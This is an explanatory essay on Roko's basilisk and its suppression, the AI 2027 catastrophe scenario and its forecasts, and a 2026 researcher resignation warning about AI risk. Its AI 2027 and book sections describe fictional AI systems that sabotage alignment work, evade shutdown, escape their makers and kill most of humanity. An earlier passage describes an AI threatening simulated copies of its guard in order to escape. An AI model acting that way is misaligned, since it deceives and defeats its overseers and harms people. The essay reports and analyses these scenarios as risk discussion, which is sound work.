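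Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit in 2014 that he had never believed Roko's version of the argument but had feared that some unknown variant might work. Since readers could gain nothing from any version, he thought common sense required him to take the post down. He also regretted yelling at Roko and not making clear that he thought Roko was wrong. People tend to describe their past motives kindly, but his 2010 reply partly supports this account, since it contains the main objection to the argument. The reply also says that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things". A reader could reasonably have taken this to mean that Yudkowsky believed in the danger.

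The ban lasted until October 2015. Moderators occasionally went through old threads and left pages of deletion notices. Members wrote about "the Forbidden Post" in code. The name "Roko's basilisk" dates from early 2011.

### How the story changed outside the forum

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the episode to the LessWrong article on RationalWiki, a site that debunks pseudoscience and fringe beliefs. The editor inferred from the ban that members believed the argument. RationalWiki later gave the basilisk its own article, which was the main source on the subject for several years because LessWrong's members could not discuss it on their own site. The article's early editors wrongly thought that Roko had been promoting the institute's plans.

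Roko's basilisk began as an objection to one design for AI, but retellings turned it into a reason to build the AI, something like a recruiting pitch for a cult. In a 2018 episode of the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley*, a programmer decides to work on a new AI because, he says, an all-powerful one will punish those who did not help it. Retellings of the paperclip maximizer mostly changed the cause of the disaster rather than the conclusion.

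Slate brought the story to a general audience in July 2014 under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". In 2015 the singer Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a music video. Three years later Elon Musk, whom Roko's original post had mentioned, thought of the same pun, looked it up and found that Grimes had already used it. They began dating, and celebrity news coverage then introduced the basilisk to people who had never heard of decision theory.

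By then the basilisk had also become a convenient way to discredit people. The blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* uses it against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It calls the basilisk an unhinged "belief" that comes from Yudkowsky's website. The basilisk did come from his website, but he rejected the argument there, and the book's case does not depend on it.

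Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) used the basilisk to mock Anthropic staff who had warned of human extinction that September. The article describes the basilisk as popular among "hyper-rationalists, futurists, effective altruists" and retells it as advice to help build the AI. The columnist, Albert Burneko, complains that the basilisk tempts people to treat the future as fixed and forget that they could refuse to build dangerous technology. This is a fair criticism of the popular version, but Roko himself wanted people to choose differently while there was still time.

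### How many members believed it

The best evidence on how many people accept Roko's argument comes from a 2016 survey of people in and around the LessWrong community. Of the 1,469 people who answered a question about whether the argument was correct, about 72% said no, and 23% said it was correct but its conclusions did not apply for other reasons. Only 75 people, or 5%, gave a plain yes. Eight people who called the argument correct had also said they didn't know what the basilisk was. A few percent of respondents often say yes to absurd survey questions, so the true figure may be below 5%.

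More people had worried about the basilisk than believed in it. About 21% reported having felt some anxiety about it, though over half of those said they worry about everything. Thirteen people out of about 1,500 said their longest spell of worry lasted a month or more. Some commenters in 2010 had also complained that reading the post increased their risk of punishment. Ziz LaSota, around whom the group known as the Zizians formed, described a similar fear on her blog.

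The survey's respondents chose to take part six years after the post, so anyone who had left in distress was unlikely to be among them. Believers might also have skipped the questions to avoid embarrassment, although only eight people seem to have skipped that part and answered the next. Correcting for these problems could not plausibly raise the 5% to a majority.

*Roko's basilisk* makes the narrower claim that some members took the argument seriously and that the community accepted most of its premises. Some members did take it seriously, but the claim about the premises needs qualifying. A person can accept that copies of a mind matter, and even that timeless decision theory is right, and still see no reason for the AI to punish anyone. The survey also gives little support to the rumor that the institute raised money from frightened believers. People who called the argument correct were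 about twice as likely as others to donate, but they gave about 5% of the total, in proportion to their numbers.

### Whether the ban caused the spread

Many people cite the basilisk as an example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress information draws attention to it. Barbra Streisand sued in 2003 to have an aerial photograph of her house removed from a website, and hundreds of thousands of people then looked at the photograph. Bostrom warned in 2011 that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, citing *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

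There is fairly direct evidence that the ban helped create the most important early source on the argument, RationalWiki's article. *Roko's basilisk* explains that RationalWiki's editors wrote the article after distressed LessWrong readers emailed them for help with an idea that the forum refused to discuss. In the 2016 survey, only 20% of those who knew the argument had read it in Roko's post. Almost as many had read it on RationalWiki, and the rest had encountered it elsewhere, such as on Reddit or through friends. Press coverage also focused on the ban because it made a better story than the decision theory.

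Two earlier posts by Stuart Armstrong, another forum member, offer a rough comparison. The first, from February 2010, described an AI that tries to escape confinement by threatening to torture simulated copies of its guard. The second, from March, was about acausal blackmail. Nobody banned either post, and neither became famous outside the forum. Unlike Roko's, however, Armstrong's posts did not tell readers that reading them was dangerous, a warning that attracts readers whether or not a moderator steps in. People pass on chain letters and cursed videos for much the same reason.

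Google searches for the basilisk's name did not pick up until late 2012, more than two years after the deletion, and later bursts of interest had their own causes, such as the Slate article and a celebrity romance. The ban may have been necessary for this interest without being enough to cause it. People can also easily overestimate how often suppression fails, because nobody hears about the cases where it works. One LessWrong commenter gave the example of Reddit's technology forum, where a filter reportedly removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before users noticed.

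Without a ban, Roko's post would most likely have drawn a few more objections and been forgotten, like most strange posts on the forum. A journalist looking for odd beliefs among AI researchers might still have found it, but with the refutations underneath and no evidence that the forum's founder was afraid of it. The ban probably explains most of the basilisk's fame and nearly all of the belief that LessWrong accepted it, though a single case isn't enough to establish this firmly.

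### What a moderator could have done

Yudkowsky reasoned that readers could gain nothing from the post, so even a small chance of harm justified deleting it. This would follow if deletion reliably reduced the number of people who saw the idea. It also leaves out the value of the replies. The deleted discussions were mostly counterarguments, as *Roko's basilisk* points out, so the people most frightened by the idea lost the easiest way to learn what was wrong with it.

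He could have left the post up and answered it calmly. More people would have read it, and a few might have lost sleep, but they would have found an explanation of why the threat fails on the same page. The editor who started RationalWiki's article on the basilisk later said that the distressed emails stopped after it went up. This is one person's recollection, and readers may have found help elsewhere, but it suggests that an open rebuttal helped.

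If Yudkowsky really feared that a cleverer variant might work, quietly removing the post would have made more sense than a furious public reply. Roko was an intern at Yudkowsky's own institute and easy to reach. He seems to have agreed fairly soon that spreading the idea was risky, so he might well have taken the post down himself if someone had asked him privately. But people had already read it and commented on it, and some would have asked where it had gone. A moderator could have given them the true but uninteresting explanation that the post had upset someone and its argument was wrong.

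A third option was to hide the post behind a warning and attach a short refutation. Anxious readers could then have avoided the post while others remained free to discuss it. Warnings also attract curious people, but anyone who clicked through this one would at least have found the refutation.

Yudkowsky's public reply made it impossible to remove the post quietly, and any case for secrecy weakened as copies spread. Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard is often to act as though it did not exist. By the end of 2012 it was too late for LessWrong to do that, and Yudkowsky had joined an uncensored discussion of the basilisk on Reddit, though the ban on his own forum lasted almost three more years.

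## AI 2027 and other detailed stories of catastrophe

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the most widely read story of AI catastrophe, was meant to reach as many people as possible, whereas LessWrong spent five years trying to keep people from discussing the basilisk. The scenario, published online in April 2025, follows an imaginary AI company month by month until its systems surpass people at everything. In one of its two endings, the systems kill nearly everyone. The story includes dates, budgets and a head count for a protest in Washington. These details make it more gripping and easier to check, but also less likely to come true exactly as written.

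### What happens in the story

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write AI 2027. His reputation for foresight came from a shorter 2021 scenario in which he anticipated American limits on chip exports and $100 million training runs. His coauthors were Eli Lifland, who ranks first in RAND's forecasting initiative, Thomas Larsen, who had done safety research at MIRI, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, and the others credit him with "the fun parts of the story". The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis in assigned roles. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started again.

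AI 2027 opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that can order a burrito but often make mistakes. A fictional company called OpenBrain focuses on building AI that speeds up AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. Late that year, junior programmers struggle to find work and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. In early 2027 China steals OpenBrain's leading model. Each generation of AI helps build the next, and by December 2027 the company has a superintelligence.

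In the AI 2027 scenario, researchers at the fictional company OpenBrain find signs during 2027 that the AI is sabotaging their alignment work. Someone quits and leaks a memo to The New York Times. A committee of company and government officials then votes on whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind.

If they keep racing, the AI designs successors that share its goals. America and China later agree to settle their rivalry by jointly building an AI that serves both sides, not realizing that both their existing systems are misaligned. Robots build factories that build more robots. In 2030, once the AI no longer needs people to keep everything running, it kills nearly all of them with a biological weapon.

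If OpenBrain slows down, it switches to a safer way of building AI. Its researchers have too little time to be sure this works, but it does. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that power would then probably pass to a small group of technology oligarchs and American officials, an arrangement he thought it fair to call "technofeudalism".

Lifland discussed the two endings in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. The group worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. They also tried to write a version in which humanity slowed down long enough to be safe, instead of getting lucky, but they couldn't come up with politics that seemed realistic.

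### How likely its writers thought it was

Kokotajlo and his coauthors called the story their "best guess" and said they were aiming for accuracy. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to surpass people (their *mode*), but their *medians*, the dates by which they gave this a 50% chance, were later.

The most likely year in a forecast can be well before the median year. Suppose somebody gives superhuman AI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 18% in 2028, 14% in 2029 and a smaller chance in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that it won't arrive that year, and the combined chance doesn't pass 50% until 2029.

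Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the project began and 2028 by the time the story came out. Lifland's was 2031. Alexander suggested that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario" and admitted that the group had kept 2027 partly because it would be annoying to change.

Some of the details were even less likely. Lifland told AXRP that the group had thought there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of AI ending up with the specific goals in the story. He also thinks it less than 50% likely that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. Many of his coauthors put that chance close to 50% when they wrote the story. Someone who had read only the race ending would probably guess that they were nearly certain it would kill everyone.

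*AI 2027* is therefore a scenario with some forecasts attached, but many people took all of it for a forecast, which Lifland partly blames on the title. In early 2026 The Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity", and several other newspapers ran similar stories. AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that journalists had compared the old mode with a new median and had mistaken Lifland's numbers for Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The group conceded that it hadn't displayed its earlier medians very prominently.

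### Readers, listeners and viewers

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reported that in the first few weeks the website had almost a million visitors and an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had 166,000 viewers. By 2026, Rodriguez and Cox described the scenario as "read by millions" in their introduction to an episode about the group's next scenario, *AI 2040*. The audience had no doubt grown, but many people who open a long web page leave after a few paragraphs, so not every visitor can be counted as a reader.

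Kokotajlo also appeared on programs with very different audiences, including *The New York Times*' technology podcast and the conservative host Glenn Beck's show. The *Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him in May 2025. *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025) opens with Douthat asking when Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, will be fully operational. One headline on the interview was "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

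Later that month Vice President JD Vance told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep going. This reasoning leads to disaster in AI 2027's race ending, but it's also a natural lesson to take from a story in which China steals the best model and stays close behind.

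Most people who know the story have probably watched it rather than read it. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism, retold it in a roughly half-hour video and expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. By December 2025 the video had 8.9 million. A BBC World Service video on the scenario was also unusually successful for the broadcaster, which suggests that much of the appeal came from the story itself. 80,000 Hours also credits its video's cinematic look, emotional ending and repeated testing of titles and thumbnails.

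On average, viewers watched 29% of the 80,000 Hours video, or roughly ten minutes. Unless people replayed parts of it, at most 29% of the views, or about 2.6 million, can have run to the end. The true number must be well below that, because the people who left early also watched some of it.

### A book and a film

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out in September 2025. Most of it is argument, but the middle section tells the story of Sable, an AI that escapes from the company that made it and eventually wipes out humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that events will go this way. They compare the future to an ice cube in a glass of hot water, which anyone can predict will melt even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go.

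Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares campaigned for months before publishing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked supporters to order the book early, because advance orders count toward first-week sales and so help a book reach the bestseller lists. They also gathered endorsements from well-known people outside the field, such as the actor Stephen Fry and the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller and brought more attention to Soares, whose decision not to save for retirement had already made the news.

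The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2026 and reached American cinemas that March. Daniel Roher, who had won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed it with Charlie Tyrell. Roher, who was about to become a father, interviews people who expect a catastrophe, people who expect a golden age, and the heads of several leading AI companies. The film shows a worried Roher trying to decide what to believe, rather than describing step by step how the world might end.

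### Who pays, and the objection to paid persuasion

A commercial publisher released the book and a Hollywood distributor released the film, but much of the online material depends on charities. 80,000 Hours spent about $50,000 and some 450 hours of staff time on its *AI 2027* video, and estimates the total cost at roughly $160,000. People watched it for 1.4 million hours, which works out at about 11 cents per hour. The charity's next video, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", had 2.7 million views and cost about $174,000, or 39 cents per hour watched.

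Other organizations fund outside creators. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has a grant program for people who make online content about AI.

Critics of paid persuasion object that it can make a few funders look like a large and independent public. Someone who sees five creators warn about AI in one month may count five separate opinions, when one organization paid for all five videos. This can happen even if every creator is sincere. If a funder picks the ten most worried creators out of a hundred and pays them to make more videos, the audience gets a skewed sample.

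Defenders of the grants usually say that the money lets people express what they already believe, and that AI companies spend far more on making their products look attractive. If recipients already held these views, the grants weren't bribes, but viewers still see a skewed sample of opinion. The companies' spending is a fair reason to want someone to fund warnings, but a viewer who has heard two paid campaigns hasn't heard an independent judgment. Clear disclosure would help more, because viewers could then count the five videos as one opinion.

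It's also unclear what the money achieves. When 80,000 Hours published its accounts, a commenter from the animal advocacy movement pointed out that millions of views aren't the same as "changing the path we're on". The charity replied that it hadn't settled on a measure of success and didn't know how much impact it was having. It guesses that an hour of video is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. At the lowest value, 11 cents per hour of viewing becomes about $33 per equivalent hour of reading, which the charity still considers cheap compared with its other programs. Another critic, Matt Reardon, complained that the video doesn't make an argument.

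### Why detail persuades

Adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely, although it makes the story less likely to be true. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in a 1983 paper on what they called the conjunction fallacy. In one experiment, they asked two groups of professional forecasters in 1982 about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

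These can't both be right, because every future with an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

The forecasters presumably found the longer version more convincing because the invasion gave them a reason for the break. *AI 2027* supplies such reasons throughout. The theft explains why the race is so close, and the close race explains why the committee might ignore the warnings. Someone who heard only that AI would kill nearly everyone in 2030 would have to think of the reasons themselves, and might well give up.

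Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in 1978 that the first group thought a Carter victory more likely than the second group did, although neither had learned anything new about the candidates. The usual explanation is that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily it comes to mind.

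Later work suggests that the effect depends on how easily people can imagine the event. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching a disease. Students who imagined familiar symptoms, such as muscle aches, then thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who had to imagine vague and unfamiliar symptoms thought it less likely. Similarly, a story about leaked memos and committee votes may make an AI catastrophe seem more likely because it is easy to imagine, while an abstract argument about misaligned goals may make it seem less likely.

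Science fiction had already given people a picture of an AI takeover. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", robots kill all but one human being. In the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, American and Soviet defense computers link up and take control of the world, much as the American and Chinese systems do in the race ending of *AI 2027*. These stories also give people a reason to laugh at the idea, which may be why so much of the scenario is set in offices.

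Fiction has influenced governments before. In 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film with a far-fetched plot in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. He asked his top general whether something like it could really happen. The general reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought, and the following year Reagan signed a directive on computer security.

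### The arithmetic of long stories

One way to resist the pull of a detailed story is to break it into steps and multiply:

P(whole story) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step 10, given all the earlier steps)

If a story has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has about a 35% chance of coming true (0.9¹⁰). At 80% a step, the chance falls to 11%. *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps, and its authors consider some of them unlikely, so the chance that everything in it comes true is practically zero. Lifland, one of the authors, told AXRP that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, even though any specific detail might be improbable.

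But multiplying can mislead too, because people tend to forget that each step's probability should assume all the earlier steps have happened. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate strong enough to survive the first three stages was more likely than before to survive the fourth, so the later figures should have been higher. Yudkowsky has used this example to warn against splitting an event into many stages and assigning each a modest probability. Similarly, in *AI 2027*, rapid further progress is much less surprising if AI has already automated AI research.

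A more basic reply is that the danger doesn't depend on this particular story. Nobody needs OpenBrain, the leaked memo or the biological weapon for things to end badly. If there are *n* independent routes to the same outcome, then

P(outcome) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If four independent routes to catastrophe each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 34%. This is the point of the ice cube comparison. But the calculation only works if the routes are independent. If all four require somebody to build a misaligned superintelligence, and the chance of that is 20%, the total can't exceed 20%, however many routes there are. An estimate of the danger therefore depends mostly on the few steps that every route shares.

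The same formula shows why a story made up only of likely events can be unrealistic. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. In any given month it probably won't, so a cautious writer would leave it out every time. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance of at least one such event is about 63%. The AI Futures Project used similar reasoning to explain why its medians were later than its mode. A market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest might each have a 30% chance of slowing AI down. None of them belongs in the most likely story, but if they are independent, there is about a 66% chance that at least one would cause a delay.

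### What critics could check

*AI 2027* came with published models and a long list of numbers, which made it easier to refute than a vague warning. Peter Johnson, a commenter, noticed that its forecasting model assumed such explosive growth that it would predict human-level AI within a few years even if it started from "a sloth with an abacus". The group replied that the assumption made sense for recent AI, though not for such a low starting point, and agreed to explain more clearly how much the forecast depended on it. Another critic, who writes as titotal, found further problems. By July 2025 Lifland had moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

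Steve Newman attacked the speed of the final months. By his reading, the forecast needs AI to make AI research about 250 times faster. Under a rule called Amdahl's law, the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits the whole:

greatest possible speedup = 1 / (share of the work that stays at human speed)

To reach a 250-fold speedup, no more than 0.4% of the work could remain at human speed. Newman thought it very likely that at least one such bottleneck would exist. The AI Futures Project endorsed a reply from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that once AI is better than the best human researchers at everything, no task has to wait for a person. He conceded that a shortage of computing power could still be a serious bottleneck. The dispute isn't settled, but it is much more specific than an argument about whether AI is dangerous.

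Wei Dai, a longtime member of the rationalist community, asked why an AI smart enough to take over the world would let its makers shut off its shared memory. It would surely notice that they had caught it misbehaving and what they were about to do. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and offered several possible explanations, such as the committee making its decision out of the AI's sight. He added that the objection might be a reason to doubt the happier ending.

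Lifland had hoped more people would respond with scenarios of their own, but most of the attention went to the year 2027. He told AXRP he was disappointed by how few good scenarios there were.

### How the story has compared with events

The AI Futures Project checks AI 2027 by measuring how fast events are moving compared with the story, which can't receive a Brier score because it isn't a list of probabilities. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. In the story, for example, leading AI companies were worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication, so the pace on this measure was roughly a third.

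*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace the story predicted. By the middle of the year, AI had scored 74.5% on a standard programming test, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Giving every prediction equal weight, instead of every category, raises the mean pace to 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions, though they published all their gradings. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the story's 2027 events would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029.

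Then AI progress sped up. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the story. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared many groups' forecasts with 18 months of events and ranked *AI 2027* among the most accurate. In the story, the largest AI company is earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Benjamin Todd is a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, and his figure for the story's overall pace comes from the AI Futures Project itself, so his assessment is only partly independent. But he also criticized his own forecasts. He had expected AI to score 32% on a difficult mathematics test by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

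Less dramatic forecasters have sometimes done well too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a survey were close to the actual results on most of the tests it covered. On the mathematics test that surprised Todd in 2026, the median forecast for 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Most of the large underestimates were for 2026.

In November 2026 the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that reality was five months ahead of the scenario on one important measure, which is how much AI speeds up AI progress. The independent evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The update calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. This isn't directly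 comparable to the 50% speedup that the scenario gives for early 2026, which covers only algorithms, and these account for about half of progress. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

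This is striking support for a date that many people had dismissed, but it depends heavily on an estimate for one company. METR would not have been surprised by a figure from 1.3 to 3. The group's own model had also given less than a 4% chance to such a large acceleration by November, which is a reason both to expect faster progress and to trust the model less.

The comparison so far covers only the story's account of AI progress and revenue. An AI company can be ahead of OpenBrain's schedule without its systems being misaligned, and Lifland's doubts about whether a misaligned AI would kill everyone don't depend on when it arrives. One part of the dispute has a deadline of the end of 2028, because the programmer Diego Basch has bet the group $100 that AI will not meet the group's definition of a superhuman coder by then.

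## The September 2026 resignation and the spread of insiders' warnings

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that AI could soon kill everyone. His announcement drew more than 150 million views in two days, while the most popular video about *AI 2027* took months to reach 8.9 million. He wrote seven short posts, with no story about how people would die. Much of their force came from his claim that his colleagues were frightened too.

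### The week after September 8

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He had spent over two years at OpenAI and then a short time at Anthropic. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) writes in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that Coxon arranged an exclusive story with *The Wall Street Journal* before he posted anything.

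On the evening of September 8, Coxon announced that he had resigned that day. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that AI developers sincerely think the technology could kill everyone before the decade is out, and that many senior ones tone this down in the press. He thought the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

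He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, but he never called it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its rivals, but he expected the race to make companies cut corners.

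Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after the thread began. He wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, who wrote that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

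The next day, Coxon spoke to the anchor Anderson Cooper on television. Two reports of the interview could both be accurate, but one is reassuring and the other alarming. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) led with the claim that people don't have to worry about AI wiping out the world yet. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) reported that Coxon said the human species might not be here in five years. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, Coxon said the development of AI doesn't look very different from *Terminator*. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) reported that he appeared on a Sunday political program on September 13.

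Politicians from both American parties responded within about a day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, on a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for an AI kill switch, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, invited senators to a briefing. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican and one of the loudest supporters of beating China at AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said the technology needed guardrails. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

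Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered on September 12 with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he believed that even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reported his warning that swarms of rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet within six months.

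paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a personal blog, quotes Amodei as telling CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The quotation rests on that blog alone, though it fits what Amodei said elsewhere. The blog also points out where the two men differ. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei's essay says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". They agreed about the danger more than about what to do.

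### How far the thread spread

Axios reported over 115 million views on September 9 and 142 million about 36 hours after the thread began. Forlini (2026) reported more than 150 million on the afternoon of September 10. *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (Geudens, 2026) includes a copy of the post showing 167 million views on September 12. The blogger paddo reported 169 million the next day, and *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) includes a copy showing the same total on September 15, with 791,000 likes. Almost nine-tenths of the 169 million views therefore came in the first two days. X counts how often a post appears on screens, so the number of people who saw it must be smaller.

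Earlier resignations attracted far less attention. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike's May 2024 announcement that he was leaving OpenAI drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in 48 hours. On these figures, Coxon reached 28 times Leike's total and about 150 times Sharma's over the same length of time.

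Coxon named a culprit, an outcome and a date, which made his warning more specific than Leike's or Sharma's. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but in the line he quotes, Leike complains that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That is a criticism of a company's priorities, and a reader could easily miss that lives were at stake. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril, but according to PC Gamer he blamed a series of connected crises, not only AI.

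### Preference cascades and thresholds

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a *preference cascade*, a rapid shift in which people voice views they had kept private because others have begun to do so. The economist Timur Kuran developed the idea to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone, even their participants. People often hide their opinions when they could lose a job, their friends or their freedom by sharing them. The risk falls as more people speak up, so a few dissenters can embolden others, who embolden still more. An opinion that seemed rare then turns out to have been common. Kuran applied this to Eastern Europe in 1989, where communist governments that had looked secure fell within months.

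The sociologist Mark Granovetter had published the underlying arithmetic in 1978. In his model everyone has a threshold, which is the number of other people who must act before that person will. At each step,

number acting next = number of people whose threshold is no higher than the number acting now

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold for the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join.

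The two crowds' average thresholds differ by only a hundredth of a person, but Granovetter noted that a newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. Similarly, Leike's colleagues may have agreed with him in 2024 despite the muted response, and the loud response to Coxon does not show that many more researchers had become afraid.

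The September episode fits Kuran's account only in part. Coxon said that people at the labs were more frightened in private, and several of them spoke up within days. Besides the three at Anthropic, paddo lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called for "extreme caution", and two members of OpenAI's safety staff. But AI researchers had already been fairly open about their fears. The heads of both companies had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Amodei had given his 25% figure to Axios in 2025. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic cofounders, signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. After that, the six statements in September were a small cascade at most, although Hubinger was unusually blunt.

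Kuran's theory might describe politicians better. Cruz fits it if he was privately worried but kept quiet because his party wanted to race China. Lambert suspects that some politicians were simply joining in on a popular issue. Granovetter's model covers them too, because it applies whatever people believe, but in that case their statements reveal no hidden opinion. Sanders was already working on his bill and needed no encouragement.

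### Why this warning spread

According to paddo, the thread went viral because Coxon's colleagues confirmed it. A resignation is one person's claim, whereas a senior colleague's agreement makes it look like a disclosure. Axios also thought the warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger backed it. His reply had 37.2 million views by September 10, roughly a quarter of what the thread had by then, so most people who saw the thread on X may never have seen it. They could have heard about it on the news, of course. The July letter is harder to explain on this theory, because it had hundreds of insiders behind it and caused much less alarm. (The blog's introduction also moves Hubinger's estimate from "the next decade" to "this decade", which brings the danger about six years closer.)

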